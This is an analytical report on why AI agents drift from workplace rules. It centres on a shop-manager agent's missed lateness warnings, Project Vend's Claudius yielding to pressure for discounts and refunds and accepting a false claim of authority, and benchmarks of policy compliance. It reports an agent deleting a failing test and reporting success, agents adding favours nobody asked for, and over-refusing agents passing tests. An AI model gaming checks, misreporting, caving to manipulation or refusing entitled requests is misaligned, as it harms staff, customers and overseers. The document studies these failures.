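*TriggerBench* has better evidence of models applying a rule to the wrong event. In some of its conversations, the user had already solved the problem before a reminder would have been due, so the assistant should have said nothing. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave the necessary reminder in 98% of ordinary cases but correctly stayed silent in only 44% of the solved ones. An agent with this tendency might warn an employee whose lateness it had already excused, although Luna's rule covers only unexcused lateness.

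Binding drift would explain Luna's lapse only if Luna had the handbook in view on the day of the third late arrival but attributed an earlier one to somebody else, or treated it as excused, and so concluded that the employee was still below the limit. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that this happened.

### The agent imitates its earlier lapses

Language models continue the patterns in their context, including bad ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more mistakes once its history contains some, and calls this self-conditioning. The models were tested on a simple but long task that required a dictionary lookup and an addition to a running total at every turn. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models in the Qwen3 family were no less prone to the effect than smaller ones, but the effect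 disappeared when the models could reason before answering.

Telling a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. Accuracy improved when the researchers showed the model only its most recent turns, which hid many of its old mistakes. Compaction may therefore help an agent that has stopped applying its rule, since a summary can leave out the bad examples, but it can also leave out the rule.

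It is unclear how far these results apply to a warning the agent failed to give, because an omitted warning, unlike a wrong total, leaves no text in the history. The agent can imitate only what it did instead, such as writing a log entry or sending a friendly reply.

Luna's rule was badly suited to this weakness because it required no warning for the first two late arrivals. Luna could have correctly logged both without a warning, leaving two examples of how to handle lateness. The third late arrival looked just like the first two, and Luna handled it the same way. By the sixth log entry, the history contained five examples of logging without a warning. Luna's remark that the employee need not worry too much would have strengthened the pattern. Imitation could explain why the lapse lasted so long. It can also explain how the lapse began, but only if Luna could not see the rule or paid less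 attention to it than to the two examples.

Counting may have added to the difficulty. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* had models keep a simple counter that they wrote out and reread at every step. Inserting blocks of other text harmed the counter far more than the rest of the task. A shop's history is mostly other text, so an agent that tracks the number of late arrivals in its context may lose count even if it remembers the rule.

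### The model or its instructions change

In the closest experiment to replacing an agent's model mid-deployment, Chen had one model write the summary and another continue the work. The violation rate depended mostly on which model had written the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it in 47% of runs with its own summaries and in 7% with GLM's. Each combination had 15 runs, so the individual figures are rough, but GLM's summaries led to fewer violations whichever model used them.

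An operator that switches to a cheaper model for its summaries could therefore weaken its agent's rules without changing the rules or the main model. The effect on the agent's work may also depend on which main model uses the summaries. When Salle and colleagues used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries, GPT-5.4's average score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

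Agents also have trouble with changed instructions. During the simulated week in *PM-Bench*, the user canceled, rescheduled or replaced some of the tasks, and the best setup handled 47% of these changes correctly. The week contained only 11 changes, but the result suggests that an agent may keep following the old version of a rule after someone has amended it.

Conflicting reports leave open whether Andon Labs moved Luna from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. If it did, the new model had no memory of writing the handbook, but neither did the old one once the text had left its context window. A deployed model doesn't normally learn from its daily work, so its information about the shop comes from its context window and files. The new model would have had the same files, but it might have written different summaries, searched the files less often, or interpreted "repeated lateness" differently.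 Any of these changes could have ended a habit of checking the handbook, if Luna ever had one.

### Constraint drift among several agents

A rule has more opportunities to get lost when agents pass work to one another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a rule still exists somewhere in the system but no longer governs what the agents do. The paper is mainly an argument, supported by a small study of private information leaks. Its five modes of drift are overlapping categories for diagnosing failures.

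| Mode | Coding example from Li and colleagues | Possible equivalent in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | The limit of three late arrivals becomes "staff should be punctual" |
| Authority drift | Permission to read files grows into permission to edit live settings | An assistant agent that may read the rota starts to approve shift swaps |
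| Information-flow drift | A secret key enters an internal message | An employee's medical excuse reaches a supplier |
| Accountability drift | Nobody can show that anyone had authorized a deletion | The agent lets a late arrival pass and records no reason |
| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success | An agent skips a reference check to fill a vacancy |

The published accounts describe Luna as a single agent, so information lost in a handoff is unlikely to explain the missed warning. Utility-induced drift better fits the replayed hiring decisions, in which the models usually dropped the reference check they had just called for. They seem to have given the check less weight than filling the job.

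### Which explanation fits the Luna case

The published prompts and Luna's log best support the explanation that Luna did not look up the handbook, which was still in its memory. When people at Andon Labs asked for a deep memory search, Luna found the handbook, so the text was still stored and the search tool worked. Luna then proposed a formal warning, so it could apply the rule once it had the text. If Luna had read the handbook and still proposed nothing, imitation or a problem with binding would be more plausible.

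Compaction probably removed the handbook from Luna's window before this failure, since that is how old text usually leaves an agent's window. A simpler possibility is that Luna wrote and saved the handbook in one session, and the software started later sessions without it. Only a record of what was in the window on the day of the third late arrival could distinguish these cases. The difference matters little in practice, because Luna didn't read the handbook in either case.

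The 11 late arrivals missing from the log need a separate explanation, because an agent that has forgotten its attendance policy can still record when people arrive. Perhaps Luna did not check the time on those days, which would match the poor results in *PM-Bench* on tasks where the agent had to look for the cue. Or Luna may have noticed the late arrivals but seen no reason to log them, because it could no longer see the policy that made the entries useful.

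### Newer models and rules that agents write themselves

Newer models keep rules better in some of these experiments but not all. In the program-building task, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, its successor GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no such improvement, with the newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7 preserving 45% of the safety rules in one round, compared with 53% for Sonnet 4.6. In *PM-Bench*, GPT-5.4 scored 73% without aids, below GPT-5.3-Codex's 79%.

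*TriggerBench* suggests why a single score can mislead. Newer OpenAI models were much more likely to raise a forgotten matter at the right moment, but also more likely to raise it when the problem no longer existed.

| Model | Gave a needed reminder | Gave it despite another request in the same message | Stayed silent when the problem was solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
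| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

An agent that behaved like the older models would fail to warn many late employees, while one that behaved like GPT-5.2 would warn more of them but also warn more employees who did not deserve it. Newer models have replaced all three. None of these tests included Opus 4.8, which is Luna's model according to the better-supported reports. Chen did test Sonnet 4.6, the other candidate, as did Zerhoudi and colleagues.

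None of these experiments had an agent write a standing policy and then apply it to a series of cases over weeks. Chen, Zerhoudi and colleagues, Salle and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tested rules that people had supplied. Most of those rules prohibited actions, whereas Luna failed to take an action that its rule required. Arjmandi's plans developed from the model's own proposals, but they covered only a few hundred moves in a game. Andon Labs' replay of the hiring decision comes closest, because the models proposed the reference check, but it covered a single decision.

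An agent might follow its own wording more easily than an operator's, or it might treat its own rule as optional. Researchers could test this by having one agent write an attendance policy and giving a second copy of the agent the same text as an instruction from its operator. Both would store the text in the same place and handle the same series of late arrivals. If the agent that wrote the policy missed more warnings, its authorship would be the likely reason. If both missed equally many, the research on rules from operators would apply much more directly to Luna's handbook.

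## What happens when people press an agent for exceptions?

An agent can have a rule in its context and still break it because someone asks. Customers want discounts, employees want their lateness excused, and managers want results by the end of the day. If an agent gives in to these requests, better memory won't fix the problem. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop for customers who enjoyed seeing what they could talk it into.

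### A discount ban that lasted a few days

In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a fridge with a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was instructed to make a profit. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. According to *Project Vend*, they talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

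One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Claudius imposed the rule it announced on itself, although a customer had persuaded it to. Its tendency to agree with whoever was writing to it may explain both why it adopted the rule and why it later dropped it.

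Forgetting could also have contributed, since Anthropic lists memory among Claudius's main difficulties. But Claudius was already giving in to requests for discounts before it had a ban on them.

Claudius did refuse, however, when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. As in Chen's compaction experiment, the rule specific to one company was more fragile than general safety norms.

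### A chief executive who approved most requests

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), described a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5), better tools, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set Claudius goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it. Anthropic hoped this would curb the discounts and free items. In one message, Cash listed two key rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval" and "No pricing under 50% margin."

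After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89%.

The approvals didn't in themselves break the rule, which only required Claudius to ask Cash. A high approval rate could be a good sign if Claudius had learned to bring only deserving cases, but the rise in refunds and credits makes this harder to believe, as does Anthropic's view that Cash wasn't much help. If nearly everyone who asks gets an exception, the approval step adds paperwork without doing much to limit exceptions.

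### From discounts to refunds

Cash's margin rule applied to prices, so a refund could reduce what the shop kept without breaking the rule. Suppose an item costs the shop $5. A 50% margin requires a price of at least $10. If Claudius sells the item for $8, the margin is 37.5% and the sale breaks the rule. If it charges $10 and later refunds $2, the shop still keeps $8, but the recorded price complies. Cash's separate approval rule did cover refunds, but Cash approved most of Claudius's requests.

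Counting only the discounts would therefore have made the shop look far more disciplined than it was. Anthropic published the changes in each category but not the totals, so the table uses invented starting figures to show what could have happened. Every item in the table sells for $10.

| Concession | Reported change | Assumed number before | Number after | Revenue lost before | Revenue lost after |
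|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 20% | Down 80% | 100 | 20 | $200 | $40 |
| Free item | Down 50% | 20 | 10 | $200 | $100 |
| Full refund | Tripled | 10 | 30 | $100 | $300 |
| Store credit of $10 | Doubled | 10 | 20 | $100 | $200 |
| Total | | 140 | 80 | $600 | $640 |

In this example, the number of concessions falls by 43%, but the shop loses 7% more revenue because a refund costs five times as much as a discount. If the average size of each type of concession stays the same, the total loss rises when 2R + C is greater than 0.8D + 0.5G, where D, G, R and C are the revenue originally lost to discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits. With half as many refunds and credits at the start, the loss would have fallen by 22%.

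Some of the refunds were surely justified, for example when an order never arrived. The shop also expanded to New York and London during the second phase, and more orders normally bring more refunds. But Anthropic says the refunds and credits replaced discounts, and that with either one the shop gave up the revenue entirely. It concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

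The agents may not have been trying to evade the rule. A customer who is refused a discount may complain and ask for something else, and an agent that tends to accommodate customers will offer whatever the rule still allows. Similarly, an agent that can no longer excuse late arrivals might start approving last-minute changes to the start of a shift. The log would show fewer excused late arrivals, but employees would come in no earlier. A limit on the total value of all concessions would be harder to get around than a limit on one kind.

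### Why a copy of the same model is a weak supervisor

Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to the two agents running on the same underlying model. A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose Claudius and a supervisor would each wrongly approve 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, only 1% of requests wrongly get through both. If they make exactly the same errors, 10% get through, the same as with no supervisor.

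Cash did refuse some requests, so its errors weren't identical to Claudius's. But both agents missed a legal problem when an engineer proposed that the shop agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both were ready to go ahead, and Cash called the price lock "brilliant". Cash canceled the plan after another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

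The setup may have made matters worse because Cash received requests for leniency from Claudius rather than from the customer. By then the customer had often persuaded Claudius, so Cash probably heard only one side. The two agents also failed to keep each other focused on business. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

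People had to correct several of the agents' other mistakes. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It didn't mention that Cash would have to approve until a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Luna had also brought up the rule only after someone prompted it.

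A supervisor running on another company's model might have different weaknesses, but Project Vend didn't test this. Developers generally train their models to be helpful, so a different model could also make exceptions for a customer with a sad story.

### What did make Claudius firmer

Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes, compares them to institutional memory, and writes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

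A required check probably also helps an agent resist pressure. If Claudius has already looked up what a tungsten cube costs, it can weigh the customer's plea against that cost. The new inventory system helped similarly by always showing Claudius what it had paid for its stock. Neither measure required Claudius to have a tougher temperament.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop lost a lot of money in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October. It is hard to say how much the procedures helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts during the same period. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts, and many employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try, and they found new ways to get things for free.

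Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. It writes that the models made business decisions from the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is plausible and would explain why both agents were too generous, but Anthropic didn't test it, for example by running the shop with a model with less of this training. The customers were Anthropic staff, who were unusually persistent and had an interest in finding faults, so an ordinary shop would probably face less pressure.

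### Service agents with a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests different agents with the same policies and the same demanding customers, using 115 tasks for a retailer and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer from a script the agent can't see. In one example, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest canceling and rebooking instead. Software then compares the final database with the one correct outcome.

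Yao and colleagues removed the policy to test how much the agents relied on it. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks. The retail rules were close to common sense, so the agent could often follow them without reading them. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence that an agent would follow a more arbitrary rule, such as issuing a warning after exactly three late arrivals.

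Only some of the simulated customers push for exceptions. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models on 13 airline tasks in which the customer's script called for pressing the agent to break the policy. They used a language model to find cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their overall scores were about the same, so an operator choosing between them by overall score would have missed the difference. The ratio is rough because there were only 13 tasks, and both models are old.

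The same researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine of them, the official answer conflicted with the written policy. Some of these answers required the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it, so an agent that followed the policy failed. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Older airline scores therefore understate how well agents performed. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a new version with corrections to the existing tasks.

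### Succeeding in every attempt

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, because an average success rate doesn't show whether customers will get the same answer as the person before them. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. So if eight customers make the same request, there is about a 57% chance that the agent mishandles at least one of them. That customer could then point to how the agent treated the others.

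To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs, C(c, k) / C(n, k), and average the result over all tasks. For example, if an agent passes four of five runs, both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts. If all eight attempts at a task must succeed, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores about 0.4%. An operator can find and work around the first agent's errors, but the second treats identical customers differently at random.

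GPT-4o fell between these extremes. It succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed all eight attempts at a task about 2% of the time. It actually did so just under 25% of the time, so it must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Newer tests are harder. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes a banking test in which the policy is spread over 698 documents and the average task requires information from about 19 of them. Later in the conversation, some customers also make claims that contradict the policy, and the agent has to refuse them.

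| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | Under 25% (of eight) |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (of four) |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (of four) |

Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a separate run of the banking test, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with a single-attempt score of 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score has about doubled since March, though the two organizations' setups may differ. Consistency also improved. GPT-5.2's score for succeeding on all four attempts was 36% of its single-attempt score, while GPT-5.5's was 55%.

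In March, even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents directly, the best of them passed only about 40% of the tasks. Sierra also found that many models took the correct steps but then added favors nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. This somewhat supports Anthropic's suspicion about helpfulness, because the agents went too far without any pressure.

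GPT-5.1 placed first on the older airline test in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranking in November 2026, with 80.0%. The top 30 entries were within about four points of one another, so their order means little. OpenRouter's example of an inconsistent agent is more informative. A customer wanted to cancel a basic economy booking that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance, which the policy forbade. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, refused in one run but canceled the booking and promised a $208 refund in another.

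An agent that is too strict can also get high scores on these tests. When the correct response is to refuse, the software checks only that the database hasn't changed. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused to help any customer would pass such a task. An operator that selected its agent on refusal tasks alone might replace an agent that refunds everyone with one that refunds no one, even customers entitled to a refund under the policy.

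Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, found steady gains in accuracy over two years but only small gains in reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, was more upbeat in September 2026, calling a reliable service agent "table stakes" in its *Hyper-𝜏-bench*. In the same test, though, agents built with an experienced engineer's help failed 18% of the tasks.

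### Pressure from colleagues and managers

Managers and other employees press agents for exceptions, as customers do. A manager's request is harder to resist because the manager may have the power to change the rule. The experiment *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of workplace pressure on a purchasing agent whose suppliers need a certificate. An employee may mention a tight budget or an urgent delivery, which gives the agent a reason to waive the requirement but no permission. The employee may also claim that a manager has approved an exception, or claim to be the department head and approve it personally.

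An agent should respond differently to a claim of authority than to a plea. A true claim may justify an exception, so the agent should check it and record who approved the exception. Claudius failed to check such a claim during a vote on a name for its chief executive. One employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested, and Claudius believed it without evidence. After some further confusion, Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore Cash to the post.

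A manager can also put an agent under pressure without asking it to break a rule. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small and medium-sized companies, a simulated manager complains up to six times in a working day that the agent has contacted too few people. In the most forceful message, the manager writes "I need a serious number by end of day" and advises the agent to use what is in the system. None of the messages lifts a restriction or gives permission, so an agent that contacts people it was told to leave alone has made that decision itself. The study concludes that compliance depends on how a company deploys an agent rather than on how capable the model is.

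In Sierra's test of agent building, a customer-service agent that a model built on its own passed at most 23.9% of the tasks, compared with 82.2% when an engineer who knew the business worked with the same class of model. The test measures more than resistance to pressure, but it also suggests that operators can gain a great deal from a better setup before they need a better model.

People at Andon Labs put similar pressure on Luna when they questioned the employee's fitness for the job without ordering a dismissal or suspending the handbook. If Luna recommended dismissal because it inferred that they wanted it, rather than because of the employee's record, it had the same fault as Claudius, but this time an employee lost a job as a result.

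## What does a lapse cost, and who pays?

Luna's lapse was only partly responsible for the employee at Andon Market losing their job. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, so the lapse kept them in work for some weeks. But it also denied them the written warning that the handbook promised, and so a chance to improve before being fired. People who rely on a manager's leniency may lose more, for example if they have rearranged a second job or a child's school run to fit the later start.

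Colleagues who kept the rule lost less. They got up on time, sometimes covered for the latecomer, and received nothing for it. On the day the shop opened 68 minutes late, customers who came in the first hour found it closed. When an agent gives refunds to whoever argues longest, as Claudius did, customers who politely pay the listed price get a worse deal.

The operator loses sales and staff time, though the amounts are hard to isolate. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, attributes the shop's financial losses to the agent's limited memory and poor decisions but gives no figures. Late openings probably accounted for a small part of those losses.

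### What arbitrators order

Under a union contract, an arbitrator can shift much of a dismissed worker's loss to the employer. The fullest remedy is reinstatement with back pay, meaning the wages the worker would have earned since the dismissal, usually minus any earnings from other jobs. An arbitrator who thinks the worker deserved some punishment can replace the dismissal with a suspension and award back pay for the time after the suspension ends.

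In *Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car* (1960), a group of workers had been fired after walking out over a colleague's dismissal. The arbitrator thought their conduct justified a suspension of ten days at most, so he ordered the company to reinstate them with back pay, minus ten days' pay and whatever they had earned elsewhere. The US Supreme Court upheld the award in substance.

Reinstatement can also be expensive for the worker. In *Eastern Associated Coal v. Mine Workers* (2000), a truck driver had twice tested positive for marijuana. The arbitrator gave him his job back but suspended him for about three months, and he lost nearly $9,000 in pay. He also had to pay both sides' arbitration costs and give the company a signed, undated letter of resignation, to take effect if he failed another test.

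Some arbitrators reinstate a worker without back pay, so the length of the unpaid suspension depends on how long the case took, not on the offense. A worker who waits six months for a decision loses half a year's wages, even if a week's suspension would have been fair.

Arbitrators canceled or reduced most of the penalties in the lax-enforcement awards that Dell'Omo and Jones studied, so an employer that punishes someone under a neglected rule should expect the same result. But these remedies go only to the worker who files a grievance and do nothing for the colleague who came on time throughout.

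### Why the operator answers for its agent

An agent has no money or legal standing of its own, so anyone it misleads has to claim against a person or a company. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days, and received no refund.

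Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company owing a customer a duty of care carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

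Luna's employee was in a similar position, because the handbook prescribed one thing and the manager had said not to worry too much about it. Andon Labs could not easily have escaped responsibility by arguing that Luna had not spoken for the company. But the employee would have had a harder time than Moffatt showing that it was reasonable to rely on what the manager said, since most people know they should open a shop on time.

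*Moffatt* is a modest precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners points out, and its decisions don't bind courts. McMillan, another law firm, notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) considered the tribunal's analysis rather superficial. The airline also failed to supply the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have raised a stronger defense.

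The result still seems right, because a company that could disown its chatbot's answers would save money by using an unreliable one. But negligence depends on fault, so an operator that had tested its agent thoroughly might argue that it took reasonable care. A claim like Moffatt's also requires a statement, and an agent may waive a late fee for a year without saying so and then charge it. The customer would then have to argue that the agent's conduct amounted to a promise, as in the doctrines of estoppel and contract modification.

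Diez's *From Hire to Fire* reviews several cases about automated decisions on workers, which raise the question of who else might be liable. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over 40 sued the supplier of the screening software after more than 100 rejections. The court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, but did not decide in that ruling whether Workday had discriminated. If such claims succeed, software suppliers could have to pay along with the employers that use their products.

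### Laws on automated dismissal

Many managers now ask AI systems for advice about dismissing staff. *How California is trying to regulate AI in the workplace* (Gilman and Morse, 2025) cites a survey in which about 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about their staff, and 64% of those used it for terminations, or about 38% of all the managers. Lawmakers have responded mainly by requiring human review and notice. None of the laws below requires an employer to apply its own rules consistently.

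| Law | Applies from | Human role | Duty of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | July 1, 2027 | A human must corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated system | None |
| California privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | None |
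| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by December 2, 2026 | A human must decide on suspension or termination | None as such, but platforms must evaluate effects on equal treatment |

#### California

Governor Newsom vetoed California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), and the veto stood in March 2026. On September 30, 2026, he signed its successor, SB 947, which is narrower, according to a California Assembly analysis. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labor federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. Two weeks before the signing, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state had such a ban.

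*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. The employer must also give the worker a separate written notice and, on request, a description of the worker's own data that the system used. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner can also order remedies such as reinstatement, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

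SB 947 probably wouldn't have saved the job of Luna's employee, because humans at Andon Labs reviewed the history and made the decision. The right to a description of the data might have helped, since it could have revealed that Luna had logged only six of 17 late arrivals. But the law gives workers access only to their own records, so the employee couldn't have used it to check whether Luna treated colleagues the same way.

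One clause could still require consistency indirectly. It bars an employer from using a system's output for discipline if the human reviewer has concluded that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A recommendation that lists 17 late arrivals but omits that the manager excused them is arguably incomplete. No court has had the chance to decide this, and an employer could argue that the clause covers facts about the worker, not the employer's record of enforcement.

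The duties of human review and notice also arise only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. An agent that fails to issue a warning has made no disciplinary decision, so nobody has to review or explain the lapse. By the time a human looks at the case, the agent may have misled the worker by tolerating the conduct for months.

California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. They also apply only if the software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves whatever the agent recommends wouldn't meet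 that test.

#### Colorado

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, came closer to imposing a duty of equal treatment. It required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it less than three weeks later.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in employment, housing, lending and several other areas. A company that uses one has to explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days and keep compliance records for three years. The person affected can ask for a human review. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have authority to override the decision and not default to the system's output.

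The statute's definition of an adverse outcome refers to "similarly situated" people, the phrase that arbitrators and courts use for comparators. It covers someone who receives materially worse terms than similar people, if this is likely to limit their access to something like a loan or a job. But the statute only gives that person the rights to an explanation and a review, and doesn't forbid the difference in terms.

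Enforcement will probably start gently. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation if that is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for a delay of at least a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also postpone the law.

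#### The European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who work through digital platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. A human has to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their account or contract, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including whether they are treated equally. This comes closest to a check on consistency, because a reviewer who looks at many decisions together can see a pattern that isn't visible in any single case. But a shop that employs its own staff, like Andon Market, is not a platform, and an evaluation every two years would miss a lapse that lasted from April to July.

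### Whether erratic enforcement deters

Lapses also weaken the rule, since people who see violations go unpunished stop expecting a penalty. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, concludes that the certainty of getting caught generally deters people more than the severity of the punishment. An occasional dismissal is therefore a poor substitute for regular warnings.

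A probation program in Hawaii tested this idea. A judge warned participants that every violation would bring a short jail stay, and the court promptly jailed those who broke the rules. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found that after a year participants had missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23% for people on ordinary probation, and were less than half as likely to be arrested again. But Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found no overall reduction in arrests in similar programs at four other sites, with about 1,500 people. Certain punishment may help only under conditions that were present in Hawaii but not at those sites.

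An experiment in Rajasthan, India, tested an attendance rule for government nurses. A charity recorded whether the nurses came to work, and the health administration promised to cut the pay of the worst absentees. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that attendance improved sharply at first. Then the administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and within about a year and a half the program had no effect. The charity was still monitoring attendance, but nurses no longer lost pay for being absent.

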